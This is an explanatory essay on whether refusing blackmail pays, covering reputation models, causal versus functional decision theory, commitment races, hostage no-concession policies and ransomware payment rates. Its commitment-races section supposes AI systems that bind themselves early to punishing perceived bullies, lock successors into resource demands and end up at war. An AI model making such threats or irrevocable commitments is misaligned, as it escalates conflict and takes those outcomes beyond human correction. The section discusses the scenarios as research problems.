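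Selten's argument needs everybody to be certain that she would rather pay, and certain that everybody else is certain of it. Kreps and Wilson replace that with a small doubt. Each threatener begins with a credence p that she is a committed type, who prefers to refuse. Let b be what a threatener gains if she pays, on a scale where staying away is worth 0 and her refusal leaves him with b − 1. He should threaten her only if the chance that she pays is above 1 − b, which is the deterrence threshold again. Kreps and Wilson show that a threatener with n encounters left, counting his own, stays away if

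p > b^n

Take b = 1/2 and p = 0.001, and suppose that there are 100 threateners. Since (1/2)^10 is about 0.00098, which is less than p, threateners stay away while ten or more encounters remain. A one-in-a-thousand chance that she is committed is therefore enough to deter the first 91.

This works because even an uncommitted victim would certainly refuse while eleven or more encounters remain. If she ever paid, everyone would know that she wasn't committed, and all the later threateners would demand money too. With ten encounters left, the overall chance that she refuses is about 51%, which is still enough to deter the threatener. With nine left, it is about 26%, and he makes his demand. If she refuses, the next threatener's credence that she is committed rises to 0.001 ÷ 0.256, or about 0.004, which makes him hesitate.

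An early threatener in this game is 99.9% sure that she isn't committed, but he would make a serious mistake if he treated this as certain. He would follow Selten's argument, make his demand, and be refused. If the chance that she is committed were one in a million, 81 threateners would still stay away, compared with 91 now, but if it were zero, none would.

For the costly threat with a demand of 1,000, b is 950 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.79, and the first 71 of the 100 threateners stay away. For the cheap threat, b is 0.999, so a threatener would stay away only if about 6,900 encounters remained. A one-in-a-thousand doubt therefore protects hardly anyone from mass messages.

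The model also assumes that refusing doesn't hurt the victim too much. In its basic version, she must save more when one threatener stays away than she loses by refusing instead of paying, which means that sH is less than 2d. Kreps and Wilson say that the same pattern appears when she saves less than this, as long as enough encounters remain. But if the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $1 million, refusing costs her $999,000 more than paying, so the reputation she gains would have to prevent at least 1,000 later demands to make refusing worthwhile. An insurance company that handles thousands of small claims can easily face that many demands, but a person with one terrible secret needs some other way to make her refusal believable.

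Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, an established firm always loses by fighting in any single market, but its rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. A reputation is worth more to the firm when it has more encounters ahead and when it cares more about the future. Even as that small chance shrinks towards zero, fighting continues to deter entry, and the probability that the firm ever has to fight also shrinks to zero. Some rivals in the model gain by entering even if the firm is certain to fight. A reputation does not deter these rivals, who correspond to unresponsive threateners.

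Threateners may be deterred even if they all know that the victim isn't committed to refusing, provided each is unsure whether the others know it. She then still has a reputation to protect among the others, so she may refuse, and each threatener has reason to stay away. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with this observation.

Threateners have reputations too. A kidnapping gang that releases a hostage without a ransom may find it harder to collect ransoms later. When the same two sides meet repeatedly and each is unsure whether the other is committed, Kreps and Wilson find that they fight a war of attrition. In each round, an uncommitted player has a small chance of giving in, and whoever gives in first permanently loses its reputation for being committed. If both are committed, neither gives in, and they go on hurting each other until the game ends.

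## Is it rational to keep refusing once the threat has been made?

Suppose a victim works out, before anyone has threatened her, that refusing blackmail is the better policy. A blackmailer who knows her policy threatens her anyway. He wants $1,000, and she is sure that he will do her $1 million of harm if she refuses. Her policy was meant to deter him, and it has failed. Suppose also that nobody will ever threaten her again or find out what she did, so she has no reputation to protect. Philosophers disagree about whether she should still refuse, because they disagree about what she should compare.

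### Two ways to compare paying with refusing

In causal decision theory, an agent compares acts by what they would bring about from now on. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums the theory up as choosing the action with the best causal effect. The agent picks the act a that gives the highest value of

expected utility given do(act = a) and everything she has observed

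The term "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that she imagines intervening to set her act to a, changing whatever that act would cause and leaving everything else as it is. Her act can't cause a threat that has already arrived, so both scenarios she compares include the threat. She is $999,000 better off in the one where she pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a rival theory. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure, meaning a fixed mathematical function from what the agent believes, wants and sees to an act. The agent looks for the output that would be best:

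expected utility given do(output of her procedure on seeing the threat = a)

This makes a difference when someone else has already worked out what her procedure will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but it would be odd to imagine only one of them giving a different answer. Similarly, if a blackmailer has accurately modelled the victim's reasoning, the victim can't sensibly imagine reaching a different conclusion while his prediction stays the same. This relation, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, doesn't require any signal to travel back in time.

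In their simplest example, a woman and her psychological twin play a game in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because that is worth an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because whatever she concludes, her twin will conclude too. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later set out the theory in a philosophy journal.

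### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply both theories to a blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer has a secret that incriminates both him and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. Once it is running, it automatically sends her a letter, and he can't stop it.

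Carl, who follows causal decision theory, would pay, since the program is already running. The blackmailer can work this out, so he starts the program. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, compares two scenarios. If her decision procedure outputs "pay" when she sees a letter, she will get a letter and lose $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer will have foreseen this and left her alone. She would therefore refuse, and as long as he predicts perfectly, she will never get a letter.

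Perfect prediction makes the problem too easy, because a woman who is going to refuse can't be holding the letter in the first place. This is the idea behind the title of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.0009 chance that he wrongly expects a refuser to pay:

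| | Someone who would pay | Someone who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the letter | 1 | 0.0009 |
| Loss if the letter comes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss | $1,000 | $900 |

Fiona refuses even after receiving the letter, though she knows the blackmailer's mistake is about to cost her $1,000,000, because her policy is better by $100 on average. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, the same as the limit on unresponsive threateners at these stakes, and above it she pays. The paper gives 0.011% as an example of a rate at which she would pay, but refusing would then cost her only $110 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost her $1,100.

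Functional decision theory sometimes recommends paying. If a blackmailer picks his victims out of a phone book, without predicting anything about them, the output of Fiona's decision procedure doesn't affect her chance of getting a letter, so she pays, as Carl does.

Before the blackmailer makes his prediction, Carl would spend up to $100 on a device that forced him to refuse, as Fiona does. Once the letter arrived, he would spend up to $999,000 to remove the device. Fiona has no use for it at either time, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this stability in her favour.

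Carl doesn't pay in response to every such letter, though. In another of their cases, an honest predictor finds out whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He writes to her only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't. An evidential decision theorist ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that she had done them. She pays, because paying would show that the house is sound. Carl and Fiona both refuse, since paying doesn't get rid of termites. People who would pay have termites as often as people who wouldn't, and they lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound.

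### "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table"

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. He imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people will keep it secret for a single payment of $1, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz says that of course the victim should pay. If he had been the kind of person who refuses, he probably wouldn't have been threatened, but now that he has been, he can no longer avoid the threat.

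Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he questions the claim that people like Fiona do better. Among people who have received the letter, those like Carl lose $1,000 and those like Fiona lose $1,000,000. Among people who might receive one, those like Carl lose $1,000 on average and those like Fiona lose $900. Both comparisons are correct. Schwarz grants that someone designing an agent to do well over its lifetime would use the second, but the best design then depends on the agent's surroundings. If somebody set out to punish functional decision theorists, the designer should build a different kind of agent.

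Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because the agent suffers for how she decides, not for what she does, but they concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) replies that critics of this move would never examine any other way of making decisions so strictly. Theorems about which theory does best also need restrictions. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves that causal decision theory beats evidential decision theory if agents have correct models and their theory affects their utility only through the act it leads to. A blackmailer who studies his victim's theory before deciding whether to threaten her violates the second condition.

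Schwarz also describes a case where Fiona's way of thinking makes someone's life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "don't have children", he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So he has children, although his decision can't affect whether he was born.

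Schwarz would make an agent resist blackmail by changing what the agent wants while keeping causal decision theory. If Carl were so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than give in, refusing would be his best act even after the letter came. In Mechanical Blackmail, giving in would have to feel worse to him than losing $999,000. Such pride would commit him to refusing, as Schelling's enforceable bet would, but nobody could buy it back from a third party. However, it doesn't adjust to the blackmailer's error rate. If the blackmailer wrongly expected 1% of refusers to pay, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, while paying would cost $1,000. Fiona would therefore pay, but a proud Carl would still refuse.

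Functional decision theory also has no settled account of what would follow if a procedure gave a different output. If Fiona's procedure outputs "refuse", then the supposition that it outputs "pay" is a mathematical falsehood, like a wrong answer to 6288 + 1048. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including both that the blackmailer sent her a letter and that he didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz asks why Fiona shouldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who pays in this situation, which is false but not impossible. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), thinks the problem is fatal, because every verdict the theory gives depends on solving it.

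Few blackmailers model their victims' reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that someone might predict a choice just by knowing that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. Suppose a blackmailer has noticed that lawyers usually pay, and Fiona is a lawyer. He has predicted her choice without running anything like her decision procedure, so on the natural reading of functional decision theory she should treat his letter as fixed and pay. Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, replies that a group's habits may come partly from how its members reason. If 10% of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they read as children, one Scot's reasoning still has some connection with the prediction. Demski admits that this connection may be too weak to change the right choice. Real victims therefore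 have less reason to refuse than Mechanical Blackmail suggests, even by Fiona's standards.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection involves a predictor rather than a blackmailer. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to find out which you would take, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

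Carl takes Right and pays $100, while Fiona takes Left. Suppose she values her life at $10 million. If her procedure outputs "Left", the chance of a bomb is 10^−24, which costs her $10^−17 on average. If it outputs "Right", she loses $100. Left is the better output unless she values her life at more than $10^26.

MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who knows exactly what each act would lead to should choose the one with the best result. A Bayesian might answer that nobody is ever certain of such things, but MacAskill replies that a similar principle would hold for people who are almost certain. A simple calculation supports him. If taking Right costs $100 and her life is worth $10 million, someone looking only at the consequences from here on should take Right unless she is more than 99.999% sure that the bomb is a fake.

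Bomb is the hardest test of treating a near-certainty as certain because the near-certainty is so much safer than any other and has visibly failed. Before Fiona looks in the boxes, she can be more confident that Left will be empty if she is going to take it than anyone could be about a car's brakes or the date of a battle. If she may ever round a probability up to one, she may do so here. A driver who hears her brakes squeal lowers her credence and pulls over. Fiona's credence also changes when she sees the bomb, since she has no doubt that it is there, but she still chooses as she would have chosen before she looked.

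A blackmail victim who keeps refusing can usually find a reason besides the odds before the threat. The blackmailer may be bluffing, he may come back for more, or others may hear that she paid. MacAskill's case removes all such reasons and leaves only the odds before the agent looked. In Mechanical Blackmail, the policy of refusing is better by $100 and the predictor errs nine times in 10,000. If those odds alone justify refusing, it is hard to see why they wouldn't justify taking Left in MacAskill's case, where the policy is better by almost exactly the same amount and the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times.

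Bentham's Bulldog gives another example. While everyone in the world is asleep, a predictor works out whether you would cut off your own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking up. She is right 99.9% of the time and wakes you only if she expects you to do it. Fiona would wake up, live for thirty years, and then cut off her leg.

### Replies to Bomb

Demski defends Fiona because he thinks we should judge a choice by its average result under the probabilities that define the problem, counting outcomes that didn't happen. If a trillion trillion women like Fiona faced the boxes, about one would burn and the rest would each save $100. He compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. But the gambler has already placed his bet, while the woman looking at the bomb hasn't yet chosen a box, and the other women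 who would have saved $100 don't exist.

MacAskill doubts that the earlier probabilities are the right ones to use. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Demski agrees that you should obviously have the hummus, because the policy that looked best beforehand was to eat whichever you turned out to prefer. In most decisions, following the best policy and acting on the latest evidence lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices in Bomb because what you would do on seeing a bomb affects how likely you are to see one.

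Another reply concerns what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, and the predictor would have put no bomb there. A real woman who then finds a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and she can take Right without making bombs more likely. Even Fiona would take Right here, since she takes Left only if the simulation also saw a bomb. But if the simulation did see a bomb, a woman looking at one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking Left does her no lasting harm and keeps a bomb out of the real woman's box. A commenter on MacAskill's essay concludes that the answer depends on whom she cares about. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because her choice matters to her only if she is real.

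Fiona might also doubt the story. Suppose that before looking she had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud who put a bomb in Left regardless of what people would choose. A policy of taking Left would then cost her $10,000 on average, while taking Right would cost $100. Even by her own reasoning, she should take Left only if she thought the chance of fraud was below 1 in 100,000. Nobody could be that sure about a stranger's record, so in practice Fiona would take Right. This makes her theory less dangerous to follow, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who can stipulate that she has no such doubts.

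### Keeping to a policy that has failed

Philosophers argued about failed policies long before anyone proposed functional decision theory. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit describes an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that no threat can influence him. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. On this view, the woman with the letter was right to become someone who refuses, but it would be irrational for her to refuse now.

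MacAskill reaches much the same conclusion by applying causal decision theory to everything, including acts, habits and characters. The best character may be one that leads to some bad acts. He objects to Parfit's phrase only because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, when the character is rational and the act isn't. But a woman who accepts this and can still choose freely will pay. A blackmailer who predicts her well will know that, so she is protected only if something would stop her from following MacAskill's advice once the threat is made.

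Resolute choice, discussed earlier as a defence against money pumps, removes this difficulty. Edward McClennen, who developed the theory, holds that it is rational to keep to a good plan as well as to adopt it. David Gauthier similarly argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is also rational to carry it out after it fails. He changed his mind about failed threats in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he said that an agent should keep to a plan only if she can expect to do better by continuing with it than she would have done if she had never adopted it.

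Parfit's hitchhiker passes Gauthier's test. A driver finds him dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he predicts that the man will pay him $1,000 on arrival. At the cash machine, the man would be richer if he walked away, but he is alive because he was going to pay. The woman with the letter fails the test because she will lose $1 million if she keeps refusing, and would have lost $1,000 if she had never adopted her policy. The test explains why keeping a promise to a rescuer seems more reasonable than holding out against a blackmailer who has already acted. But a blackmailer who knows that she uses it can expect her to give in as soon as he threatens her, so she is as exposed to blackmail as Carl.

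*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that Fiona's defenders should call her choice loyal rather than rational. It proposes making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In a retelling of Bomb, a man weeps in front of the boxes and reaches for the safe one, but can't bring himself to betray his past self. The author thinks people can make such a commitment but leaves open whether they could keep it when their lives were at stake. In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), another defender of the theory describes all these cases as new forms of the old question of whether to pay the blackmailer.

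All these writers can agree that the victim should bind herself beforehand to refuse, if she can and if doing so will deter enough blackmailers to be worth it. If she has arranged to forfeit more by paying than paying could save her, she doesn't have to decide who is right, because refusing is then better even by Carl's reckoning. The dispute matters if she has only her own resolve to rely on. If she is then certain that the man isn't bluffing and that nobody will learn what she did, her only remaining reason to refuse is that the policy looked good beforehand, and Bomb shows how much she could lose by acting on that reason.

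### The Baron and the Countess

So far the blackmailer has only predicted what his victim will do. He can also commit to carrying out his threat whatever she has committed to. *The Blackmail Equation* presents Yudkowsky's model, in which Baron Chastity threatens to reveal his affair with the Countess of Rectitude unless she pays him. If the affair comes out, each of them loses 100. If she pays, she loses 10 and he gains 10. The table shows the Countess's best reply to each of the Baron's four tactics, with the Baron's payoff first in each pair of numbers.

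| The Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet whatever she does | 10, −10 | 0, 0 | Refuse |
| Tell whatever she does | −90, −110 | −100, −100 | Refuse |
| Tell only if she pays | −90, −110 | 0, 0 | Refuse |
| Tell only if she refuses | 10, −10 | −100, −100 | Pay |

The Baron does best with the last tactic, blackmail. Revealing the affair would ruin him too, but that doesn't matter because he never has to do it. He could threaten to burn down his palace as well. He could also demand 99, and she would still pay to avoid losing 100.

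This works because the Countess treats the Baron's tactic as fixed and chooses her best reply to it. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a superior epistemic vantage. If the Countess had it instead, she could choose "never pay", and the Baron would have to treat that as fixed. Blackmail would then bring him −100, so he would keep quiet. They can't both have this vantage, since each would have to be right that the other was treating his or her choice as fixed. The Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, can have it over the Baron, for example by promising to shoot him if he tries blackmail.

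A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* says that whoever commits first wins. If the Baron has already bound himself, the Countess will lose 100 by refusing, so it is too late for her to commit. Others reply that she may always have been disposed to ignore any commitment made to exploit her. She would then refuse to pay even if the Baron had committed years before she heard of him. But the Baron may be disposed to ignore dispositions like hers, and the idea of rationality doesn't determine which of them has to give way.

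When someone commits matters less than who knows about it. If the Baron and the Countess each commit before hearing from the other, both lose, like Schelling's two bargainers whose letters cross in the mail. Committing first helps the Baron only if the Countess finds out before she commits, believes him, and isn't already disposed to ignore him.

Suppose the Baron has to decide whether to bind himself without knowing if the Countess is committed. With a demand of 10, he gains on average only if the chance that she isn't committed is above 100 ÷ 110, or about 91%. With a demand of 99, the chance need only be above 100 ÷ 199, or about 50%. Now suppose the Countess expects him to threaten her unless he learns that she is committed. At a demand of 10, committing is better for her only if there is more than a 90% chance that he will find out in time. At 99, a chance of just over 1% is enough.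 So as the demand rises, both have more reason to commit without waiting to find out what the other has done.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences are bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to anyone who has already committed to a threat. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the others have done. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to throw his steering wheel out of the window wins. If both do it at once, they crash. Like the Baron and the Countess, they can be "first" only in the sense of what each knew when he committed.

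Hurrying also leads to worse commitments, because an agent that wants to commit early has less time to think. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide, after only a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas about which demands are fair. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war. A person who refuses all blackmail runs a similar risk whenever she and the other side disagree about what counts as blackmail.

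*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could avoid being influenced by another's commitments by making its own before simulating the other. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. He now claims only that his method might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from growing into a disaster.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the research institute Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a similar example. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check whether the other has done so, so both may lock in the demand before finding out. A reader objected that clever agents would already have a policy that gives nobody a reason to threaten them. The author replied that such a policy deters only those who know about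 it before they commit. Someone may have committed earlier, guessing that the agent would have a different policy.

The institute therefore looks for ways to make clashes less harmful without changing what either side demands. It calls these safe Pareto improvements. For example, the Countess might come to care about an otherwise worthless portrait as much as she cares about her secret, and give in just as readily to threats against it. The Baron would then rather threaten to burn the portrait, because carrying out that threat wouldn't ruin him. If he were committed to his threat and she to refusing, the portrait would burn but the affair would stay secret. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rest on promises that others can later verify were kept.

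The difficulty is that a blackmailer has less reason to avoid making a threat if he loses less by carrying it out. The Baron loses 100 if he has to reveal the affair, but perhaps nothing if he burns a portrait, so he might threaten a Countess he would otherwise have left alone. The agenda describes a related problem, that agents may demand more once they expect conflict to do less damage, and the other side may then refuse to take part.

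Most people can't bind themselves as firmly as the agents in these models, which protects them from some of the worst outcomes. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. When Kokotajlo first read about making choices based on the odds before the evidence came in, he resolved to do so from then on. He is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

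## Do refusal policies deter kidnappers and ransomware gangs?

Governments have refused to pay kidnappers for decades, and companies increasingly refuse to pay criminals who break into their computers. Their experience gives a rough check on how rarely victims must pay before threats stop being profitable and how many criminals would go ahead anyway, which together determine whether refusing works.

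### A pledge not to negotiate

The United States settled on its policy of no concessions to terrorists in March 1973, after the group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon publicly refused to give in, and the terrorists killed both men hours later. The usual argument for the policy is that terrorists will stop taking hostages if they gain nothing by it.

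Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to ask when a government would want to bind itself to such a pledge. As Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain, the government first chooses how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. Let θ be the chance that the attempt fails, and q the chance that the government concedes if it succeeds. If failure is worth F to the terrorists, a concession M, and holding hostages without a concession N, they attack when

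θF + (1 − θ)[qM + (1 − q)N] > 0

Suppose θ = 0.3, F = −50, M = 100 and N = −10. The terrorists attack only if q is above about 0.29, so the government can deter them without being perfectly firm. But if publicity makes holding hostages worth 25 to them even without a concession, they attack even when q is 0, so no pledge can stop them. If more security then raises θ to 0.4, the pledge works again as long as q stays below about 0.11.

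The government also has to keep its pledge after a capture, and it doesn't know beforehand whom the terrorists will capture. If the harm to it from conceding is 40, and the harm from refusing is 10 for most hostages but 90 for a class of schoolchildren, it will want to make an exception for the children. Economists call this policy time-inconsistent, because the government prefers it in advance and regrets it later. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in Lebanon in the 1980s.

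A pledge not to concede works reliably only if terrorists believe it, the government knows the consequences of refusing in advance, terrorists gain nothing except through concessions, and security is good enough to make attempts fail. Sandler and Arce think all four conditions are doubtful in practice. They suggest that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment, or a severe punishment for conceding, to hold itself to the pledge.

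### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. They compared three groups: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for conceding. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives the share of cases that ended in concessions:

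| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The groups differ less than you would expect from their labels, since even in the ten conceding countries, kidnappers won concessions less than a quarter of the time. The last two groups also overlap, because eight of the ten conceding countries belong to the European Union.

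Brandt and colleagues treated kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and estimated from the data when that rate had shifted. They then estimated how much it rose when terrorists won concessions. They found that concessions led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more over the whole period.

The highest figure, 87%, is the increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by mostly keeping to their policy, according to the passage that Jenkins quotes. It depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release (Horner, 2016), instead presents it as a difference between countries that negotiated and countries that didn't. Sandler told Horner that a government that gives in to free one hostage is "essentially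 trading one for one", because terrorists will take about one more.

*Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) covers 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries. For each country and year, the researchers combined the number of events, deaths and hostages into an index and compared it with the share of events in which anyone negotiated. Their coefficient implies that a 1% rise in that share raises the underlying count by only about 0.3%. They report a rise of about 0.7%, but that figure is for the index, which is a logarithm. Failed negotiations seemed to do more harm than successful ones, perhaps because they leave terrorists thinking that another attempt might work. In monthly data, more negotiation was followed by more terrorism in Iraq and Lebanon but by less in Colombia.

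### Are Americans any safer?

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counted at least 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

The policy seems to matter much more after the capture. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American ones. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four Americans died. Hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference. But 12 of the 16 French deaths came after France began to take a harder line in 2010, and some of those 12 hostages died during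 rescue attempts or were killed in reprisal for them.

These release rates make the "one for one" argument less decisive. Suppose that jihadists take 100 hostages from a country that refuses to concede and free 25, the rate for American hostages. If conceding leads to 87% more kidnappings, they take 187 from a country that concedes. If they free 81% of those, about 36 don't return, compared with 75 from the country that refuses. Concessions would have to nearly quadruple the number of kidnappings before refusing left fewer people dead or in captivity. This comparison overstates the benefit of concessions by attributing the whole difference in release rates to policy. It also leaves out what terrorists do with the money; Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy.

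Jenkins wrote his review for the RAND Corporation, which has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s, and he discloses that he took part in cases where families or companies paid ransoms. He found little historical evidence that the American policy reduces kidnappings, though he thinks it may be worth keeping for other reasons. Kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. The database he used has 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals carried out 18 of them, and unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out another 118. They wanted cash and didn't mind whether it came from a government, an employer or a family, and the American policy never stopped families or employers from paying.

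Early cases from South America fit both sides of the argument. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, and within about fifteen months kidnappers had won the release of 40 more for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused, but kidnappings continued there too, often for publicity. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas turned to corporate executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. In Jenkins's view, kidnappings fell mainly when governments caught the kidnappers and broke up their organisations. θ plays this role in Lapan and Sandler's model. Killing terrorists may not have the same effect, since Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally didn't reduce kidnappings.

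### Why the kidnapping studies disagree

Nobody has a reliable list of who paid. When a Syrian jihadist group freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after negotiations by Qatar, everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom. If researchers count some secret payers as refusers, refusing will look less effective than it is.

Counting hostages by nationality doesn't show how much risk each person ran. If 10,000 Americans and 2,000 French citizens work in a region, and kidnappers take 50 of the Americans and 20 of the French, more Americans are hostages but a French citizen is twice as likely to become one. Jenkins points out that kidnappers in North Africa may take more French people because more of them are there. New America's totals don't adjust for how many people from each country are present, so they don't rule out that the policy protects Americans.

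More kidnappings can also lead to more concessions. A group that kidnaps for money will take many hostages and release them for ransom, while a group that wants to film executions will do neither. When the first kind of group becomes more active, concessions and kidnappings will rise together, even if concessions don't encourage kidnapping. Arin and colleagues try to account for this by using figures from earlier years, but a group's aims can last for years.

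Comparing nationalities may also miss the main benefit of refusing. If kidnappers seize any Westerner they can find and learn the nationality later, American refusals make kidnapping any Westerner less profitable. Americans and Italians then share the protection equally, so comparing them shows no effect. Arin and colleagues looked for effects of this kind between countries and found none distinguishable from chance.

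The estimates from Brandt and colleagues allow a rough guess at r, the share of threateners who don't respond to the policy. If concessions raise kidnappings by 87%, refusing leaves 1 ÷ 1.87, or about 53%, of the kidnappings that would otherwise have happened. At the lowest estimate, 26%, it leaves about 79%. These shares are probably too high for a pledge that everyone believed, because some kidnappers of Americans may have hoped for one of the exceptions. But even a true share of 10% would be far above the limit of 0.1% in the earlier example of a $1,000 demand and a $1 million harm. The data are less informative about how often a government must refuse. Kidnappers kept taking Americans even though about 89% of cases ended without concessions, but many of the kidnappers wanted something else.

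### How many victims pay ransomware gangs?

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Gangs now usually steal data as well and threaten to publish it. Because they mostly want money and there are thousands of cases a year, the record should be easier to interpret than the one on kidnapping, but companies with something to sell collect most of the figures.

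Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, bases its figures on its own clients. It belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software and so benefits if people think that victims with good backups needn't pay. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, estimates payments from the money it can trace. The security company Sophos surveys organisations, and Ransomnews collects cases in which the victim's decision became public. Their figures appear in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), an interview with a Coveware specialist, TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*, Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) and DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026).

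| Who collected the figure | Which victims it covers | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its clients, April to June 2026 | 19% |
| Coveware | Those clients who suffered only data theft | 15% |
| Chainalysis | All victims in 2025 (estimate) | 28% |
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 48% |
| Ransomnews | Public decisions, January to August 2026 | Just under 9% |

Most of the differences come from who is in each sample. Sophos leaves out victims who stopped the attack before encryption, the group with the least reason to pay. Ransomnews misses victims who paid quietly. Coveware's sample is its own clients, who had already hired a specialist.

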